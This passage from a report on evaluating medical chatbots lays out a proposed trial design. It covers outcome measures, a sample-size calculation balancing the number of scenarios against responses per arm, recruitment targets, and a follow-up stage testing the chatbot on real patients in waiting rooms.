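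The main outcome would be the share of responses that chose an accepted level of care. The researchers would also report missed emergencies, unnecessary hospital visits and the share of responses that named a relevant condition. They would save the conversations to see where correct advice was lost, and publish the full plan before recruiting anyone.

Suppose an improvement of 5 percentage points is the smallest that would matter to a health service. To have an 80% chance of detecting it in each of the two main comparisons, with a stricter P-value threshold of 2.5% because there are two, the standard error of the difference must be no more than

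5 ÷ (2.24 + 0.84) ≈ 1.62 points.

The standard error has two sources, the limited number of responses and the limited number of scenarios. If the benefit of a chatbot varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of 10 points, then

(standard error)² = 10² ÷ *S* + 4,947 × 1.2 ÷ *n*,

where *S* is the number of scenarios and *n* is the number of responses per arm. The figure 4,947 reflects the chance variation in responses if accuracy rises from 43% to 48%. The factor of 1.2 allows for two responses from each person, with a correlation of 0.2 between them.

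| Scenarios | Responses needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number would be enough |
| 48 | About 10,900 |
| 96 | About 3,700 |
| 192 | About 2,800 |

With ten scenarios, the first part of the formula alone is 10, well above the limit of 1.62², or about 2.6. Doubling the scenarios from 48 to 96 reduces the required responses by about two-thirds. Doubling them again reduces the responses by much less and requires much more work from doctors.

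With 96 scenarios and 40 responses to each, every arm would need 3,840 responses. If each person answered two scenarios, three arms would need 5,760 people. About 7% of participants left the Oxford trial partway, so the team should recruit around 6,200 to allow for similar dropout. The Chinese trial enrolled slightly more than that and finished in about two months, quickly enough for the models to remain reasonably current.

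The starting accuracy has little effect on this calculation. Starting at 60% instead of 43% would reduce the second part of the formula by only about 5%. The 10-point variation between scenarios matters far more, but it is a guess, so the team should estimate it in a pilot study before settling on a final size.

The larger set would also make the results for emergencies more precise. Each arm would have 960 responses to the 24 emergency scenarios, so the margin of error on a difference between two arms would be about 5 points, compared with nearly 13 for each level of care in the Oxford trial.

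A second stage could test the better chatbot on people with real symptoms in waiting rooms. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes a precedent, a Canadian study that gave a symptom checker to 581 people in emergency departments and primary care clinics and used physicians' triage decisions as the reference. In the second stage, researchers would randomly assign patients to use the chatbot or their usual sources while they waited, then ask them where they thought they should go for care. A doctor who hadn't seen their answer or the conversation would examine them and decide how urgently they had needed care.

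About 385 patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%. The study would miss some of the most urgent cases, because staff would have to treat the sickest patients at once, and it would miss people who stayed at home. To find those who should have come in, researchers would have to recruit people when they first looked up their symptoms and follow them for several weeks, whether or not they saw a doctor.
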